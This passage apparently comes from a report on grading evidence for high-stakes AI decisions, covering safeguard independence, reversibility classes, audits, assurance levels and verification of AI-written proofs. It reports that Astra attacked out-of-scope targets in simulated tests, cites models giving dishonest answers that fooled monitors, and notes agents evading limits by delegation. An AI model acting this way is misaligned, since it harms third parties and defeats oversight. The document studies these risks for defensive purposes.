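The general rule for two failure probabilities *a* and *b* is

$$\max(0,\; a+b-1) \;\leq\; P(\text{both fail}) \;\leq\; \min(a,b)$$

With 10% and 20%, the result can be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The middle row assumes that the failures are independent. Without evidence for that, the operator should plan for 10%, which means treating the checker as adding no protection beyond the interlock.

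The gap becomes enormous for very reliable systems. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that vote on each answer, so that the system fails only if at least two are wrong. Each version fails once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. The chance of a system failure in an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they don't.

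An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that different versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently. They had 27 versions written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this happens because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each of two programs fails only on a random half of those. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail on 0.0025% of them, but they fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times more.

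The same problem probably affects an organisation that uses one language model to check another, since both may have been trained on similar text and may fail in the same situations. Separate experiments still found that diverse versions do better than a single one, so diversity is worth having. Safeguards of different kinds should have fewer failures in common, because an interlock reads the crew register, a protective relay measures current, and a person can look out of the window. The operator should still check for hidden connections, such as a shared clock or power supply.

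Testing the safeguards together directly measures how often both miss the same unsafe command. If the pair blocks all of 299 varied unsafe commands, the joint miss rate is below 1% at 95% confidence, whether or not the safeguards are independent. Srivastava also asks for a test with both safeguards degraded. R-BED records one of four levels of assurance for each safeguard: (1) someone has installed it, (2) reviewers have approved its design, (3) tests have met limits set in advance, or (4) an independent party has verified those tests. Where the consequences are high, a safeguard needs at least the third level to count, and Srivastava expects the fourth.

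### Which actions need human approval

An assistant with permission to "manage the northern network" can take many actions, and only some are dangerous. R-BED sorts individual actions by how easily someone can undo them.

| Class | Meaning | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Drafting a switching plan |
| R1 | The system can reverse it automatically | Moving load to a spare line that switches back if it overheats |
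| R2 | Reversing it takes effort or compensation | Cutting power to a factory |
| R3 | Irreversible | Putting current into a line where a crew may be working |

The organisation declares the lowest class at which a person must approve each action. Srivastava doesn't prescribe one. R2 is a sensible starting point for the grid. If staff had to approve every R1 action too, they might see hundreds of harmless requests in a shift and start approving them without looking. Starting at R3 would let the assistant cut off factories without approval.

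Approval shouldn't be the only protection for R3 actions. Srivastava wants tests with planted errors to use a realistic workload, and treats the claim of oversight as refuted if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. An organisation should therefore combine approval with a limit such as the interlock. If the organisation has neither, it should withhold R3 authority from the assistant.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for anyone to approve them. A short circuit can destroy a transformer within seconds, so waiting for approval would itself cause irreversible damage. Conventional protective relays with simple, tested logic already disconnect the transformer, often in about a tenth of a second, so the assistant does not need to take over this task.

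The class also depends on circumstances. Cutting power to a street is R2 on a mild afternoon but may be R3 if a patient there depends on a home ventilator. Several R1 actions can add up to an R3 outcome, as when an assistant shifts load to one spare line after another until none is left, so the operator should classify whole sequences as well as single commands. R-BED also prevents an assistant from getting around its limits by delegating, because the agent that receives the task gets no authority that the assistant lacked.

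An operator can then widen the assistant's authority in stages, collecting new evidence at each.

| Stage | What the assistant may do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Record the command it would give while staff do the switching | No unsafe command in 299 real incidents |
| Approval | Send commands that staff approve | Reviewers catch enough planted errors |
| Limited control | Carry out R1 actions alone | The safeguards pass joint tests, and the grid survives the stress scenarios |
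| Wider control | Carry out some R2 actions alone | A new Level 4 decision for each kind of action |

At 200 incidents a year, the shadow stage takes one control room about 18 months. Supporting a claim of at most one unsafe command per 10,000 incidents would take one control room 150 years, or twenty control rooms seven and a half years. Staging therefore doesn't remove the need for limits and proofs. It also can't show how the grid responds to the assistant's commands until the assistant starts issuing them. Its main advantage is that each mistake happens while the assistant can do only limited damage.

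### Probability and confidence in intelligence

Some irreversible actions rest on a forecast, such as a commander's order to strike because an AI system predicts an attack. The intelligence services have rules for how to express such judgements. US Intelligence Community Directive 203, in its 2015 version, gives analysts two sets of terms with a fixed meaning:

| Terms | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
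| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Probability is how likely an event is, and confidence is how well the evidence supports that estimate. Suppose two analysts give the same estimate, that an attack on the grid is likely. One has intercepted plans and two independent sources, and the other has a single informant whom nobody has checked. The second analyst should express much less confidence, because one new report could move the estimate to 20% or 90%.

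The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. A reader might otherwise take "high confidence" to mean "very likely", although an analyst can have high confidence that an attack is unlikely. The directive also requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations.

A commander needs to know both the probability and how much confidence there is in it. The commander can compare the probability with the threshold for acting, and low confidence shows that more evidence might change the answer. Low confidence is no reason to ignore a warning when the response is a minor precaution, such as moving repair crews. But it is a strong reason to delay a strike, which cannot be undone, if waiting is possible.

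An AI system that outputs "90%" gives a probability without its basis. To judge that basis, analysts need to know how often the system's earlier forecasts came true. If 18 out of 20 forecasts at 90% were correct, the record matches the stated probability, but it is also compatible with a true rate as low as 68%. For events such as a surprise attack, the system may have no comparable record. Directive 203 governs how analysts report the support for their judgments, but not how much support a strike requires, so the commander still has to set that threshold.

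### US rules on AI in national security

The US rules come from several documents with different legal standing. The firmest is a statute, the defence authorisation act for 2025. In it, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This provision is a statement of policy and doesn't specify tests or evidence.

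For other weapons, the main document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the department can amend it without congressional approval.

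The broadest rules have the least certain status. Raman and colleagues describe President Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024, which called on agencies to identify and prohibit unacceptable levels of risk from AI. A companion framework explained how to do this. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the memorandum and ordered a review of actions taken under it. Revoking the order did not alone cancel the memorandum, but the review gave officials a way to suspend or replace it. An agency should confirm the memorandum's current status before treating it as binding.

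OMB's April 2025 rules for high-impact AI in federal agencies exempt national security systems. An agency that uses AI to decide on benefits therefore has clearer public requirements than one that uses it to choose targets. Classified rules may be stricter, but outsiders can't check them.

### The Astra designation

In August 2026, OpenAI paused any internal work on its unreleased model Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls, although it hadn't finished measuring the possible danger. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model would reach its "Critical" level.

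On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later, it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

In R-BED's terms, the claim that Astra was below the Critical level was unresolved in August, and OpenAI was right not to treat Astra as safe. Precautions need less proof than assurances of safety, so the company didn't have to wait for the September finding before pausing some of the work. The precaution also caused fairly little delay, because the first release came less than four weeks after the warning.

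A later test gives some support to enforcing limits from outside the model. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for dangerous use, switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates don't show how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, but they are too high to rely on the model to stay within its assignment.

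Limited access is also easier to reverse than full release. OpenAI can cut off a customer who uses Astra through its service, which makes that decision R2. Publishing the model's weights would be R3, because nobody could recall the copies. Even limited access can have irreversible results, since a customer who uses Astra to find a security flaw still knows about the flaw after losing access. OpenAI therefore has to choose the first users carefully and watch what they do with the model.

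## Who checks the evidence and who signs

In the power grid example, laboratory staff ran the 300 simulations and also decided that a brief overload did not count as unsafe. If the same staff approved the assistant for a control room, nobody outside the team would have questioned the decision about overloads. Organisations can prevent this by having different people produce, check and act on the evidence, with greater separation between them as the possible harm grows.

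| Level | Who may check | Who may approve | Must they be different people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone on the team | The team's leader | No |
| 2 | Someone outside the team whose budget doesn't depend on the answer | Whoever controls the money or answers for the public claim | No, as long as that person did not produce the result |
| 3 | A group with its own reporting line, or an outside party | A named senior person who did not build the system and doesn't answer for its commercial success | Yes |
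| 4 | Both an independent internal group and an outside party, at least one of which tries to break the system | A named executive who answers for the possible harm, with a safety officer who can refuse | Yes |

No standard prescribes this table, and nobody has tested it. The separation at the upper levels follows Srivastava, who wants every approval to have a name, a date and an expiry. An approver may make an exception by recording the reasons and an end date, but the exception doesn't change the status of any claim. If the evidence on ice storms is unresolved, it stays unresolved after the executive signs, and a later reader can see that someone accepted a risk.

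None of these separations should apply to stopping a system. A single engineer who sees the assistant behave strangely should be able to switch it off and explain afterwards, because a precaution needs less proof than an approval.

A five-person laboratory can't form its own independent review group, but it can exchange reviewers with another laboratory, provided the two don't simply approve each other's work.

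### How independent a checker is

Srivastava grades the independence of evidence on a four-point scale:

| Grade | Who produced the evidence | Grid example |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | The team that builds or operates the system | The assistant's developers score its simulations |
| I1 | A separate team in the same reporting line | A test team scores them, under the manager who also runs development |
| I2 | An independent function with its own reporting line | Internal auditors who report to the board repeat the scoring |
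| I3 | An external party with no commercial dependence on the outcome | A publicly funded university group runs its own simulations |

When the possible harm is high, Srivastava rules out evidence that comes only from I0. Evidence from an I1 test team would satisfy this rule even if the team manager's bonus depended on the release. That is a weak minimum for a control room, so Level 3 requires at least I2.

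An independent check can make approved results more reliable. Suppose 80% of the results that reach review are sound, and every reviewer passes 95% of the sound ones. If colleagues on the team also pass half of the unsound results, 88% of the results they approve are sound. If outsiders pass only a fifth of the unsound results, 95% of the results they approve are sound. These rates are invented, but an organisation can estimate its own by giving reviewers some reports with planted mistakes.

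Srivastava warns that independence does not make evidence correct. An outside firm that reruns the laboratory's 30 basic scenarios will learn no more about ice storms than the laboratory did, but an employee who has worked through three winters in a control room might find the gap in a morning. The checker therefore needs relevant knowledge as well as independence from the team.

The way auditors are paid complicates the top grade. An auditor on a fixed fee still gets paid after reporting a problem, but may lose the next contract. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between audit work and the industry. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

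### Internal audit

Most large listed companies already have internal auditors, who review how the company manages its risks and report to the board. Their position corresponds to I2. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines what such auditors could do at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board would approve it.

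The auditors could look at three things, which Gomez and colleagues compare as follows.

| What auditors examine | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous capabilities, refusals, quality of tests | Fast | High | High |
| The systems around it: access controls, monitoring, incident response | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance: who decides, who escalates, who can override | Slowly | Low | Low |

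Developers already focus mostly on testing the model, and outside evaluators do much of that testing. Governance audits are cheaper and may find problems that model tests can't. At OpenAI, for instance, an auditor could have traced an earlier warning from the person who raised it to the person who could stop a run, and might have found the gap that kept news of the agents' message board from the leaders who needed it.

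The company also has to decide whether to use its own staff or an outside firm. Its own staff can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, but they may hesitate to criticise people they work with. An outside firm is more independent of those people, but using one exposes the company's secrets more widely. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an internal head of audit brings in specialists and limits what each can see.

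Audits can be annual, quarterly, continuous or triggered by events. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. If one company released models at that pace, an annual model audit would miss about two-thirds of its releases. Annual audits might be fine for governance, which changes more slowly.

Auditors' access ranges from organisation charts to code and live logs. More technical access improves the findings but gives thieves another route to the model. Gomez and colleagues analyse these choices but don't report a trial at an AI developer. They also relay a concern that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies run by their founders. Auditors shouldn't approve releases, because they would later have to audit their own decisions.

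### The four AI Assurance Levels

Outsiders who distrust a company have little reason to trust its internal auditors. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels for audits by third parties with access to non-public information.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its interface, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
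| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety cases, staff interviews | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered hardware |
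| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections, several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

The two lower levels differ mainly in how far the auditors rely on the company's statements. At AAL-1, they mostly accept them, while at AAL-2 they repeat a sample of the company's tests and verify that the model they examined is the one customers use.

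Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 now as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in it. They said AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be practical in 2027, but called both dates uncertain.

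They want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may strictly control its public chatbot but give an internal version much wider permissions. An audit limited to OpenAI's public products would have missed the research model most involved in the Hugging Face attack.

The paper leaves open which assurance level each use of AI needs. A reasonable starting point is AAL-1 for a Level 3 decision that relies on a developer's safety claims, and AAL-2 for Level 4. But even AAL-2 auditors assume that the company isn't deceiving them. A grid operator can avoid depending on that assumption by putting limits outside the model, such as an interlock that keeps current from reaching registered crews even if the developer has hidden a flaw.

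### Where checking may be weakest

Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that claims about AI become harder to reproduce as more depends on them. They call this an "evidential inversion" and illustrate it with five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What depends on it | How well others can reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a standard image test | Little to a moderate amount | Well: code, model and test set are public |
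| Score on a general knowledge test | A moderate amount | Moderately: the questions are often public |
| Share of harmful requests that a model refuses | A lot | Poorly: usually only a summary figure |
| A red team found no worrying help with weapons | A great deal | Barely: a description without a protocol |
| A model poses little systemic risk | Government policy | Almost not at all: no method to trace |

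They consider this a measurement problem, because people can't find errors in a test they can't examine. They cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tried. A reader who sees only the final safety score can't tell whether the monitors were fooled.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also describe the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment remained secret, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the main safety claims. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose this example because they consider it the most cooperative disclosure they could observe.

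The argument is plausible, but the ratings are the paper's own, and the transparency index behind some of them scores whole companies, so it doesn't show how reproducibility varies between a company's claims. Weak standards may also be only part of the reason the gravest claims come with less evidence, because testing whether a model can help make a weapon produces material that nobody should publish.

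In Navaie's pilot for ECAISA, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is small, and the 95% interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so a quarter of such papers could still have such a check.

Only one person coded the papers, so nobody could measure whether a second reader would have agreed. The coding also depended on what each paper cited, so a replication published after the paper would not count. A study with two coders and at least 30 papers is under way.

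The pilot suggests that independent checking is uncommon in alignment research, but it doesn't show that checking gets rarer as the stakes rise. Testing that would require comparing high-stakes and low-stakes papers. If outside checks existed for 40% of low-stakes papers and 10% of high-stakes ones, a study would need about 30 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone does such a study, the possibility that high-stakes claims are checked less often is a good reason to ask who has checked one, but not enough to assume that nobody has.

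### When evidence is too sensitive to publish

Some evidence would help attackers if it became public, such as the sensor readings that make the grid assistant fail. Navaie's code offers four ways to handle such material:

- publish everything
- publish with dangerous details removed, and record why
- share the sensitive parts only with vetted outsiders
- announce now that the material exists and why it is secret, and release it once the danger has fallen

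A committee has to record five things for each restriction: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how bad the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, which of the four options applies, and when to reconsider. A missing item is a reason to refuse the restriction.

The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer unconnected to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. Companies may use their internal safety team in place of the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but claims about preventing catastrophic failure still need a named external reviewer. For claims that support deployment, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that review medical research. The members sign a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld and the date for reconsidering the decision.

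Anyone can appeal a decision. A new committee then reviews it, and at least half of the members must not have taken part in the original decision. Giving the lead researcher a seat is a weakness, because that person may prefer to hide an embarrassing result. An organisation could let the researcher give evidence to the committee but not vote.

When even a confidential panel can't see the evidence for a claim, Vishwarupe and colleagues let authors mention the claim only as background. Authors may not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

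In one invented example, a paper makes three claims. The first is that a model's refusals of dangerous requests rise from 71% to 94% on a published test, which anyone can rerun. The second is that the model is below a danger threshold, and the evidence is a 2,400-prompt test shown to the panel. The third is that the model was used for 90 days without a serious incident, but nobody outside can check those records. A reader may treat the 90 days as context but must look to the two tests for support.

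Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote this rule for conference papers, but it also makes sense for Level 3 and Level 4 decisions, where "outside" means outside the team and its management. A defence ministry can't show a targeting test to a university, but it can show it to reviewers with security clearance in another agency. Delayed release counts as disclosure under Navaie's code, but an approver should not rely on unreleased material until someone outside has checked it.

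The rule against uncheckable evidence should cover only claims of safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues would also not let such evidence establish that a model has crossed a threshold. That suits a journal, but a decision maker who waited for outside confirmation of a secret warning could leave a dangerous system running.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce reviewers

Companies might respond to stricter rules by publishing less or by publishing outside peer review. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that peer review gives companies credibility that their own websites can't. They add that a company's refusal to show evidence even in confidence is informative about the claim. It is only weakly informative, however, because a company may also refuse for fear of leaks or lawsuits.

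Brundage and colleagues estimate, with high uncertainty, that an outside audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $200 million loss, and an AAL-1 audit would prevent half of such losses. The audit would save $1 million on average, so it would be worth buying. It would not be worth buying for a $200,000 research programme, where a colleague's review is enough.

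Some checks take much less time. Under the conference proposal, most authors would spend a few minutes establishing that their paper makes no safety claim about an advanced model. The others might need several hours to list each claim, its evidence and its limits.

The shortage of reviewers is harder to solve. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the companies under review. They propose a panel of five to seven members, made up of academics and staff of national AI safety institutes. Members would serve three-year terms, and there would be a record of who opened which file. They would stand aside if they had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years. A pilot would cover at most five papers per cycle, and a single expert could handle confidential material that isn't dangerous.

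The rule on past collaboration makes the shortage worse. The paper by Brundage and colleagues alone has 48 authors, including staff of several organisations that evaluate AI models, and under a strict reading none of them could review another's work for five years. The paper suggests accrediting auditors and letting them form teams, so that a security firm could examine the servers while biologists examine the tests on pathogens. This would use scarce experts more efficiently but wouldn't quickly add new ones. For now, organisations should save outside reviewers for Level 4 and for Level 3 claims that internal reviewers can't judge.

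### Results that AI systems produce

AI systems can now write research papers much faster than experts can check them. In October, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) counts 719 in the public repository and reports that about 42% of the main results have versions in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. OpenAI warns that some of the results without Lean versions could have issues. If each manuscript took an expert 20 hours, reading them all would take more than eight years of full-time work.

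In *HAIF*, Bara (2026) proposes that every AI output have a named human owner. Bara argues that people check AI work less carefully because it looks polished, when they should check it more carefully. A system can write a 20-page report in seconds, but the skilled people it was supposed to relieve then need hours to find its errors. Teams should therefore budget for checking before they generate anything. Nobody has tested Bara's rules in practice.

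An owner's signature doesn't show that the owner understood the proof. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, grade mathematical results by who checked the reasoning:

| Grade | Check |
|---|---|
| A-0 | Neither a qualified person nor a proof assistant has checked all the essential reasoning |
| A-1 | The authors or their collaborators have checked the whole chain |
| A-2 | A qualified expert who didn't help to develop the proof has checked it |
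| A-3 | A proof assistant such as Lean has checked a formal version |

An A-0 proof can be a useful lead at Level 1 if the team labels it unchecked. Tian and Narayanan want at least A-1 before anyone publishes a theorem, with rare exceptions. Levels 3 and 4 call for A-2 or A-3 because they separate producers from checkers.

Calculations receive a separate grade. N-0 means the proof doesn't depend on any calculation, and N-1 means ordinary numerical evidence, such as a simulation. At N-2, an exact or otherwise rigorous calculation settles a precise claim. At N-3, someone has also independently reproduced that calculation or formally verified its link to the theorem. The weakest essential step determines how far anyone can trust the result.

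Suppose an AI system claims that no two simultaneous line failures can overload a grid with 100 lines. It argues that checking the hour of peak demand is enough, and a computer checks all 4,950 pairs of lines for that hour. A second team repeats the calculation exactly, so the calculation is rated N-3. But nobody has checked the argument about peak demand, so the reasoning is still at A-0. Current can take a different route at night, when some power stations shut down, and a pair of failures that is harmless at the peak might then cause a blackout.

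### What a passed check certifies

Eigner and colleagues distinguish the claim, which is the author's statement, from the artefact, which is the formal statement or code that a program checks. Even A-3 doesn't certify the claim. If an AI system mistranslates the claim, the program may correctly approve an artefact that doesn't match it.

They cite several ways this happens in Lean. A formal version of an estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the author had *m* + 4. A statement can still compile after "odd" is changed to "prime". Lean also assigns 0 to the greatest lower bound of an empty set, so an object that doesn't exist can look well defined. Eigner and colleagues report a mathematical result that no algorithm can always detect an unfaithful translation, so a person has to make the final judgement.

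Two AI systems can agree and still be wrong, because both may misread the claim in the same way. If the program's result is 99.9% likely to be right and the translation is 90% likely to be faithful, the chance that both are right is at most 90%, however many programs accept the same translation.

Eigner and colleagues propose a procedure for finding such mismatches:

1. A person states the claims, and nobody changes them once checking begins.
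2. Several tools check each claim, and each works from the original statement, never from another tool's translation.
3. An auditor turns each formal statement or program back into plain language and compares it with the claim.
4. The auditor changes an important condition and runs the check again. If it still passes, the check didn't use that condition.
5. A person decides what to do about each difference.

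If a sentence has two meanings that could lead to different answers, the tools check both. In a trial on two claims, one reading of an ambiguous claim proved true and the other false. The trial shows how the procedure works but is too small to measure how many errors it finds.

For the grid interlock, a proof that passes Lean's check might be about lines on the crew register, while the operator's claim is about lines where a crew is working. An auditor who restated the formal statement in plain words would notice the difference.

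### How strongly to word the result

Even a faithful check supports only a limited claim. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes "claim drift", in which a modest finding turns into a stronger claim as people write it up. On the paper's claim ladder, wording stronger than "proposed", such as "supported", "demonstrated" or "general", needs stronger evidence. The paper also recommends that authors put each claim next to the stronger one they can't yet make.

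| AI output | Evidence | Supported claim | Claim that needs more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new use for a drug | Selected laboratory tests | The idea has support under these test conditions | The drug works in patients |
| An algorithm or proof | Program tests or a proof checker | It meets the stated requirements | It explains how something in the world works |
| A complete research paper | Benchmarks, run records and review scores | The system can automate much of the work in a limited setting | AI can make discoveries in any field |

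When the evidence is too weak, the author can collect more, use a weaker verb, narrow the conditions or present the claim as a possibility. The framework is conceptual, and the paper doesn't test whether writers who use it make fewer exaggerated claims. But the paired sentences are easy to add and help reviewers spot exaggeration.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) shows that a result can look complete and still fail review. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

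Two papers are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But they had studied the questions and could judge whether the agents had answered them, which can't be determined just by checking that the code works. A laboratory that uses agents for research should have someone with that knowledge read each result before anyone signs it.

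## How grading fails and how levels are kept current

The consequence level determines how much evidence people ask for before they approve a result, so a wrong level can undermine an otherwise careful approval. An organisation may set the level too low at the start, find arguments for lowering a demanding level, use a result for a more consequential decision than the one it was graded for, or keep relying on evidence that no longer holds.

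### Too low from the start: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor wrongly showed the nose was too high relative to the airflow, and software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's larger engines tended to tip the nose up in some conditions.

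Before certification, Boeing had to classify the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't. It chose "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The requirements for design, crew procedures and training depend on this classification, according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents. Boeing therefore had to show only that the systems behind MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard.

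The classification depended on how pilots would react. Boeing assumed, as Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance allowed, that they would quickly recognise and correct the problem. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the tail surface that MCAS controls but did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real flights, the failed sensor also made the control column shake and set off airspeed and altitude warnings, so the airline pilots had to deal with several problems at once instead of the one that the test pilots faced.

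The aircraft had the same fault on the flight just before the first crash. That crew switched off the motor that moves the tail surface, switched it back on, saw the problem return, switched it off again, and landed safely. The NTSB found that this crew and the two that crashed all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing also changed MCAS during development. In March 2016, it revised MCAS to work in slow flight, reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the same hazard class. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes how MCAS went from a fairly harmless function to a much more aggressive one. Boeing did not consistently update its hazard assessment as MCAS changed. The FAA had delegated many of the approvals to Boeing and knew too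 little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently.

In R-BED's terms, Boeing credited the pilots as a safeguard when it set the grade. Without that credit, a function that can repeatedly push an airliner's nose towards the ground belongs at Level 4. Boeing would then have had to test the pilots' reactions as a separate claim, with all the alarms on.

Aviation takes pilots' responses into account when grading faults because many ordinary faults would otherwise fall in the top class. The NTSB wants manufacturers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they make assumptions about how pilots will respond, and it wants the FAA to develop better ways of testing those assumptions. The Joint Authorities Technical Review favours designs that rely less on pilots to prevent an accident.

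A low grade is less reliable when it depends on someone reacting correctly, especially if the design has changed since the grade was set. The grid adviser's grade depends on staff refusing its bad advice. They refused 46 of 50 planted errors, but if the training shifts were quiet, the result is weak evidence of how they would react in a storm, when dozens of alarms go off. The operator should repeat the test with the alarms on and treat the use as Level 4 until staff pass.

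### Disputing the grade: the EPA's climate document

In 2009, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which gave it a legal basis for regulating them. A technical document summarised the scientific evidence. The agency's inspector general later concluded in *Procedural Review of EPA's Greenhouse Gases Endangerment Finding Data Quality Processes* (2011) that this document was a highly influential scientific assessment, the stricter class in the OMB bulletin.

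Twelve federal climate experts had reviewed the document, but one of them worked for the EPA, and the agency had not published the panel's findings and its own response, which the stricter class required. The EPA replied that the class did not apply because the document was not itself an assessment and only summarised existing ones, which had already been extensively peer reviewed. The inspector general considered choosing what to include a scientific judgement in itself, but did not examine whether the science was correct.

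Both sides had a point. Another review of the underlying assessments would probably have added little, but a summary can mislead even when every source is sound. An outside panel could have limited its review to what the document included and how it presented that material.

One warning sign in such disputes is that people argue about what kind of document they have instead of what decision depends on it. The EPA used this document to support a finding with consequences for much of the economy, so grading by use would have led to a demanding grade whether or not it was an "assessment". Organisations can avoid later disputes by settling the grade before the work starts. If the team objects, someone outside it should decide, and the higher grade should apply until then.

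Vishwarupe and colleagues propose disclosure tiers for conference papers with similar protections. Reviewers can challenge the tier that authors choose. The rules also cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, whatever it concludes, so authors can't avoid them by wording the conclusion carefully. Penalties start with a request for revision. If authors refuse to change an unjustified tier, reviewers treat the claim as weaker, and a bad-faith request for confidential review leads to rejection. An organisation could likewise limit the use of a result until the team that produced it accepts the right level.

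### Moving to a weightier use

People can also put a result to a new use without deciding whether the old evidence is good enough for it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier aircraft configuration without checking closely enough that they suited MCAS on the 737 MAX. This can happen with AI measurements too. METR's time horizon measures task difficulty, but people also use it to support budgets and regulation.

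Four changes should prompt an organisation to grade a result again:

| Trigger | Grid example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A new audience | An operator uses the laboratory's published figure to approve an adviser | Level 2 becomes Level 3 |
| A larger sum | Two extensions turn a $400,000 programme into a $1.2 million one | Still Level 2, but an outside reviewer replaces a colleague |
| A step from advice to action | The assistant starts to open breakers on its own | Level 3 becomes Level 4 |
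| The loss of other evidence | The operator discovers errors in its own records from two winters | The level stays the same, but the simulations gain influence |

The second row assumes that the organisation requires outside review above $1 million. That limit should apply to the combined total, because three decisions of $400,000 would each fall below it if counted separately.

Losing other evidence is the easiest trigger to miss, because the result itself hasn't changed. If the manufacturer in the FDA's vial example stopped measuring samples to save money, it would depend entirely on the software.

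R-BED also calls for reassessment when a system gains authority, when its performance drifts, and after an incident or near miss. To notice such changes, an organisation can list the decisions that rely on each result and require anyone who wants to add a decision to ask the person who graded the result. A common warning sign is a figure that appears in a budget request or slide presentation without the conditions that came with it.

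### Evidence that goes stale: SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that OpenAI helped publish in 2024, after software developers screened them for errors. An AI system tries to fix the code in each problem, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. AI developers often quoted their models' scores when they released new ones.

OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

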